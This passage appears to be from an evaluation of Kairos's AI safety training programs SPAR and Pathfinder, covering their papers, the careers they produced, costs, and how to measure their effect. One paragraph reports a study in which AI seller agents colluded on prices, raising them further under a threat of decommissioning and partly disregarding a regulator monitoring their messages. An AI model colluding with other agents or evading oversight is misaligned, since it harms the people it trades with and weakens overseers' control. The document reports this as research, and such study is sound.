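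"Most" may overstate the share of projects that led to papers. Kairos ran 126 projects in 2025, and 50 papers would be 40% of those. It is fairer to leave out the fall projects, whose teams had barely finished, but SPAR had already run at least 75 projects before them, not counting its two rounds in 2024. Fifty papers would be a majority only if those two rounds had fewer than about 25 projects combined, which seems unlikely because SPAR had 18 in the first wave of fall 2023 alone. However, the count may be incomplete, since teams can publish long after a round ends without telling Kairos.

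In December 2025, SPAR announced that NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, had accepted projects from earlier rounds. It did not say whether the projects were accepted to the main conferences or to their workshops, which usually take shorter or less finished work and reject a smaller share of submissions.

At least one SPAR project led to a main-conference paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which NeurIPS accepted in 2024. It found that whether a chat model refuses a harmful request depends largely on one simple pattern in the model's internal activity. The paper is good evidence that a SPAR project can grow into important research. But the project continued in MATS, which deserves part of the credit, and the paper came out in June 2024, before Kairos took over SPAR, so Kairos's grants can't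 have paid for it.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues did all the work for *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) in SPAR and presented it at an ICML workshop. They used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so at least some of the work took place during or after Kairos's first round. They simulated a metals market in which five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded for 30 rounds. Sellers valued each lot at $80 and buyers at $100, which made $90 the competitive price.

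Sellers who could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but the average sale price rose only from $87.71 to $90.52, with overlapping margins of error. Their total profit fell, probably because they made fewer sales. The average price rose much more, to about $96, when a "CEO" threatened to decommission sellers who let their profit margins slip. Warning sellers that a regulator was reading their messages lowered prices, but made almost no difference if they also faced the CEO's threat.

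A third project, from the fall 2025 round, was *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether people and AI together catch more mistakes than AI alone, which matters if people are to supervise AI systems that outperform them. The researchers gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people. On the questions used to test the combination, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and a system that chose between the human and AI answers based on the confidence of each was right 69.3% of the time.

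The gain could have been larger, because on 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong. A system that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. The model's confidence was often as high when it was wrong as when it was right, so it was a poor guide to when human help was needed. Showing people the model's two best guesses helped them on the hardest questions, but mostly because they accepted correct suggestions, not because they caught errors.

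This is a useful negative result, and the team credits SPAR with the project's existence. The paper has 16 authors, which is unusual for SPAR, where a typical team has about four mentees. A count made at the end of a round misses much of what the round produces. This paper, for example, came out in May 2026, five months after the round's Demo Day.

### The 80 careers

SPAR and Pathfinder aim to produce people who work on AI safety, so jobs are a more direct measure of their results than papers. In its 2026 funding announcement, Kairos said it had found around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. Using all its past program data, Kairos had an AI agent search for participants who now work full-time in the field. Staff then checked each match by hand to confirm the job and decide whether the employer was truly committed to AI safety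 or policy.

Kairos calls the count conservative and describes its standard for employers as relatively high. The method probably misses people, because staff could remove the agent's false matches but had no similar way to notice participants it overlooked, such as those who put little about themselves online. The count also leaves out part-time work and probably students doing a PhD on AI safety. If the program data cover Pathfinder's organizers but not their groups' members, the count leaves out those members too.

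Around the start of 2026, Kairos put its totals at more than 800 people for SPAR and more than 120 university organizers. Eighty out of 920 is about 9%, but this rate is only rough, for several reasons:

- Some people took part in both programs, and the 800 may include mentors, who often had jobs in the field already.
- Kairos published the review months after those totals. Adding the 400 or so mentees of spring 2026 would lower the rate to about 6%.
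- Recent participants have had little time to find jobs, and many are still students. Leaving out the mentees and fellows of fall 2025, on the assumption that none of them had found a job yet, would raise the rate to about 15%.
- "All historical program data" may include people who took part before Kairos ran the programs, or who attended the workshops it took over in 2026.

Kairos also believes that a large fraction of these careers are mostly due to its programs. It notes that it reaches people early, that many of the 80 had dealt only with its programs on their way into the field, and that it surveys participants before and after each program. It admits that its effect on these careers is harder to be sure of than the jobs themselves.

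These are reasonable grounds for giving SPAR some credit, but participants might have entered the field without it. Someone who has only joined SPAR might have joined another program if SPAR had rejected them. Surveys can record a change in someone's plans, but people who apply to an AI safety program are often already moving towards the field. One mentee, Greta, was offered an AI safety role at Google during SPAR and believes the experience helped. It may well have, but someone who could get that offer before finishing a part-time program was probably a strong candidate from the start.

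Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to have an impact, down from one to three years. The way it selects these participants is one problem with the estimate. Another is that Kairos bases it on how quickly recent participants have changed careers, and the slower ones haven't had time to do so. For example, the estimate couldn't include a mentee from fall 2025 who starts an AI safety job in 2027. Kairos could largely fix this by listing everyone it considered promising in one early round and recording how many had changed careers after six, 12 and 24 months. It would also need to define impact, since a new employee may take months to do anything useful.

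### A university group in Vancouver

Lucy and Josh, who founded UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia in 2024, wrote one of the more detailed accounts of a university group. They took part in FSP before their first academic year began, and they received funding from Open Philanthropy's program for university groups. Their account is therefore evidence about the kind of support Kairos offers, although Kairos was only just taking over FSP at the time. Kairos's co-founder Neav Topaz commented on a draft, so the account is not completely independent.

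The group's founders had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety. Instead, 58 people applied to its first introductory course, more than 50 people took part in its programs over the year, and its leadership team grew to 12.

Josh had also hoped that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to make many students change their career plans. To test this, the group asked participants in the first course how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty-two people answered after the first session and 16 after the last. Agreement changed little, and Josh concluded that the course had at most a modest effect. A small rise would have been weak evidence of an effect anyway, because the students who stay until the last session are probably the keenest at the beginning.

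The students were also reluctant to do more than attend. Nobody completed an optional project over the reading break, and only two people came to a short hackathon just before exams. Only one participant in the first course wanted to help teach the next one.

Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group influenced at least some of them. That is about 14% of the roughly 50 participants, higher than Kairos's rough estimate of 9%, though Lucy and Josh were probably less strict about what counts. Josh is disappointed partly because he had very high expectations.

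The founders changed course more clearly than most of their members. Lucy did a full-time AI safety fellowship in London during the second semester, and both planned to work directly on AI safety after handing over the group. This fits a claim in *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a collection of ideas from an organizers' workshop, that organizers have often had the most impactful careers to come out of these groups. If so, Pathfinder could be worthwhile even when the groups it funds change few minds. But people who start an AI safety club are already unusually committed. Lucy and Josh decided to start theirs after meeting other organizers at a Global Challenges Project workshop, more than a year before Kairos took over those workshops.

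### Alumni of other fellowships

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of a much larger group, 647 people from nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job, including MATS and GovAI. About 80% still worked in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional, and several readers were surprised that it was so high. Clay used AI tools and made quick judgments about who counted, without a formal definition. The figure also covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field may be less likely to do.

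The nine fellowships, which did not include SPAR, mostly take people who are nearly ready for a job, while SPAR accepts undergraduates who may not look for one for years. Clay's definition was also looser than Kairos's. SPAR's 9% rate therefore does not show that it is nine times less effective.

In the same data, thirteen people had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, more than between MATS and any other program. The true number is probably higher, because people often leave less prestigious programs off their profiles. Clay doesn't say how many went in each direction, but most probably did SPAR first, because MATS is the more senior program. When someone does SPAR, then MATS, and then gets a job, both programs can report the same career as a success, so a funder that adds up these reports will overestimate what its grants achieved.

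Only about 12% of the 647 people had listed an earlier AI safety fellowship. Even allowing for missing entries, many people seem to reach the later fellowships without a program like SPAR, so some of SPAR's successful mentees could probably have gotten in without it. SPAR may still help others who would otherwise have failed to get in.

### Cost per participant

Kairos has not published a cost per participant for SPAR or Pathfinder. When Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project, Topaz wrote that the project's three-day workshops cost about as much per participant as SPAR, and that their effect on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. The workshops could therefore be up to ten times better or worse value than SPAR, so the comparison is little help in choosing between them.

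Kairos's two published grants from 2024 and 2025 totaled about $1.08 million. In 2025, it trained about 470 SPAR mentees and supported roughly 80 university organizers, so a crude estimate is about $2,000 per participant. Dividing by the 80 careers instead gives about $13,500 per career.

Both figures could easily be far too low. They are calculated as if Kairos had no other income, though it probably had more money for university groups, and as if the programs caused all 80 careers. The calculations also give a SPAR mentee and a Pathfinder organizer the same cost, though some organizers receive money for a whole group. But the cost per participant would be lower if Kairos had not spent all of the grants by the end of 2025.

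The grant amounts also exclude the time mentors donated. At two to ten hours a week, the leaders of the 80 projects in fall 2025 would have spent between about 2,000 and 10,000 hours in total supervising mentees over 13 weeks. Some of that time helped mentors with research they wanted to do anyway. The rest was a loss to the field, especially when the mentor was an experienced researcher who could have been doing more valuable work.

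At $13,500 per career, Kairos would have to produce about 3,700 careers with the new $50 million. It is spending part of the money on other things, such as starting new organizations, but the figure gives some idea of how much more Kairos now has to achieve.

### Whether the training speeds up AI companies

All of this assumes that having more people work on AI safety is good. The commenter who feared that safety training helps AI companies move faster was especially worried that the real shortage might be in political work. If so, better safety research could remove an obstacle for the companies without making anyone safer.

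The organizer who replied guessed that Kairos's programs produce many more safety researchers than capabilities researchers. Clay's data from other fellowships give this some support. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. About 80% worked in AI safety, which is roughly 17 for every fellow in a non-safety role at those companies. Not everyone in those roles makes AI more capable.

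But this ratio is not reassuring if the commenter is right that the companies are short of safety researchers, because the people on the safety teams are then part of the problem. Anyone who thinks safety teams make AI companies more careful would see Greta's job at Google as a success, though someone who thinks they mainly help the companies move faster might see it as a failure. Kairos could make its figure of 80 careers more informative by publishing how many are at AI companies and how many are in government, universities or nonprofits. It could also report how many participants have turned down or left jobs they thought were doing harm.

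### How to measure the counterfactual effect

SPAR is unusually well placed to measure its effect, because it rejects thousands of people and says many are nearly as good as those it accepts. Kairos could ask each mentor to rank the final candidates before making offers, then follow the last person each mentor accepted and the first person each rejected. After two years, it would search for everyone in both groups the same way it searched for the 80, and the staff checking the matches wouldn't know who got a place. If a mentor can't choose between two candidates, Kairos could draw lots, which would make the comparison fairer.

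The study would need a lot of people, because most applicants, accepted or rejected, don't get AI safety jobs. If 9% of accepted applicants and 3% of rejected ones got such jobs, Kairos would need about 240 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate among rejected applicants was 5%, it would need about 630. With one accepted and one rejected applicant from each of the 137 projects in a round like spring 2026, the study would take about two rounds in the first case and five in the second.

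Many rejected applicants would join other programs, and some would get into SPAR through a different project. Kairos would have to leave out those who got into SPAR another way or compare people by whether they got a place on any SPAR project. It should keep the people who joined other programs, because a funder wants to know what SPAR adds to the options people already have. Kairos hopes that Talent Commons, its shared database of participants and job applicants, will eventually help organizations track the effects of their programs. The database could make the follow-up cheaper, although people can opt out, and those who have left the field may have the least reason to remain listed.

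The study of borderline applicants would show little about the top 10% of mentees, and Kairos expects the most promising people to account for much of its impact. It also wouldn't measure the effect of competition for jobs. If a SPAR mentee gets a post that an equally good rejected applicant would otherwise have filled, the accepted group looks better but the field has no more people working in it. Kairos could ask employers how close their second choice was to the mentee they hired, and whether they would otherwise have left the post empty.

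Measuring Pathfinder's results requires a different comparison, because the program works through groups. Kairos could follow universities where it narrowly rejected an organizer, and check a year later whether each had a group and how many of the group's members had gone on to a research program or a job. Kairos would only have to record applicants' scores and keep in touch with those it rejected.
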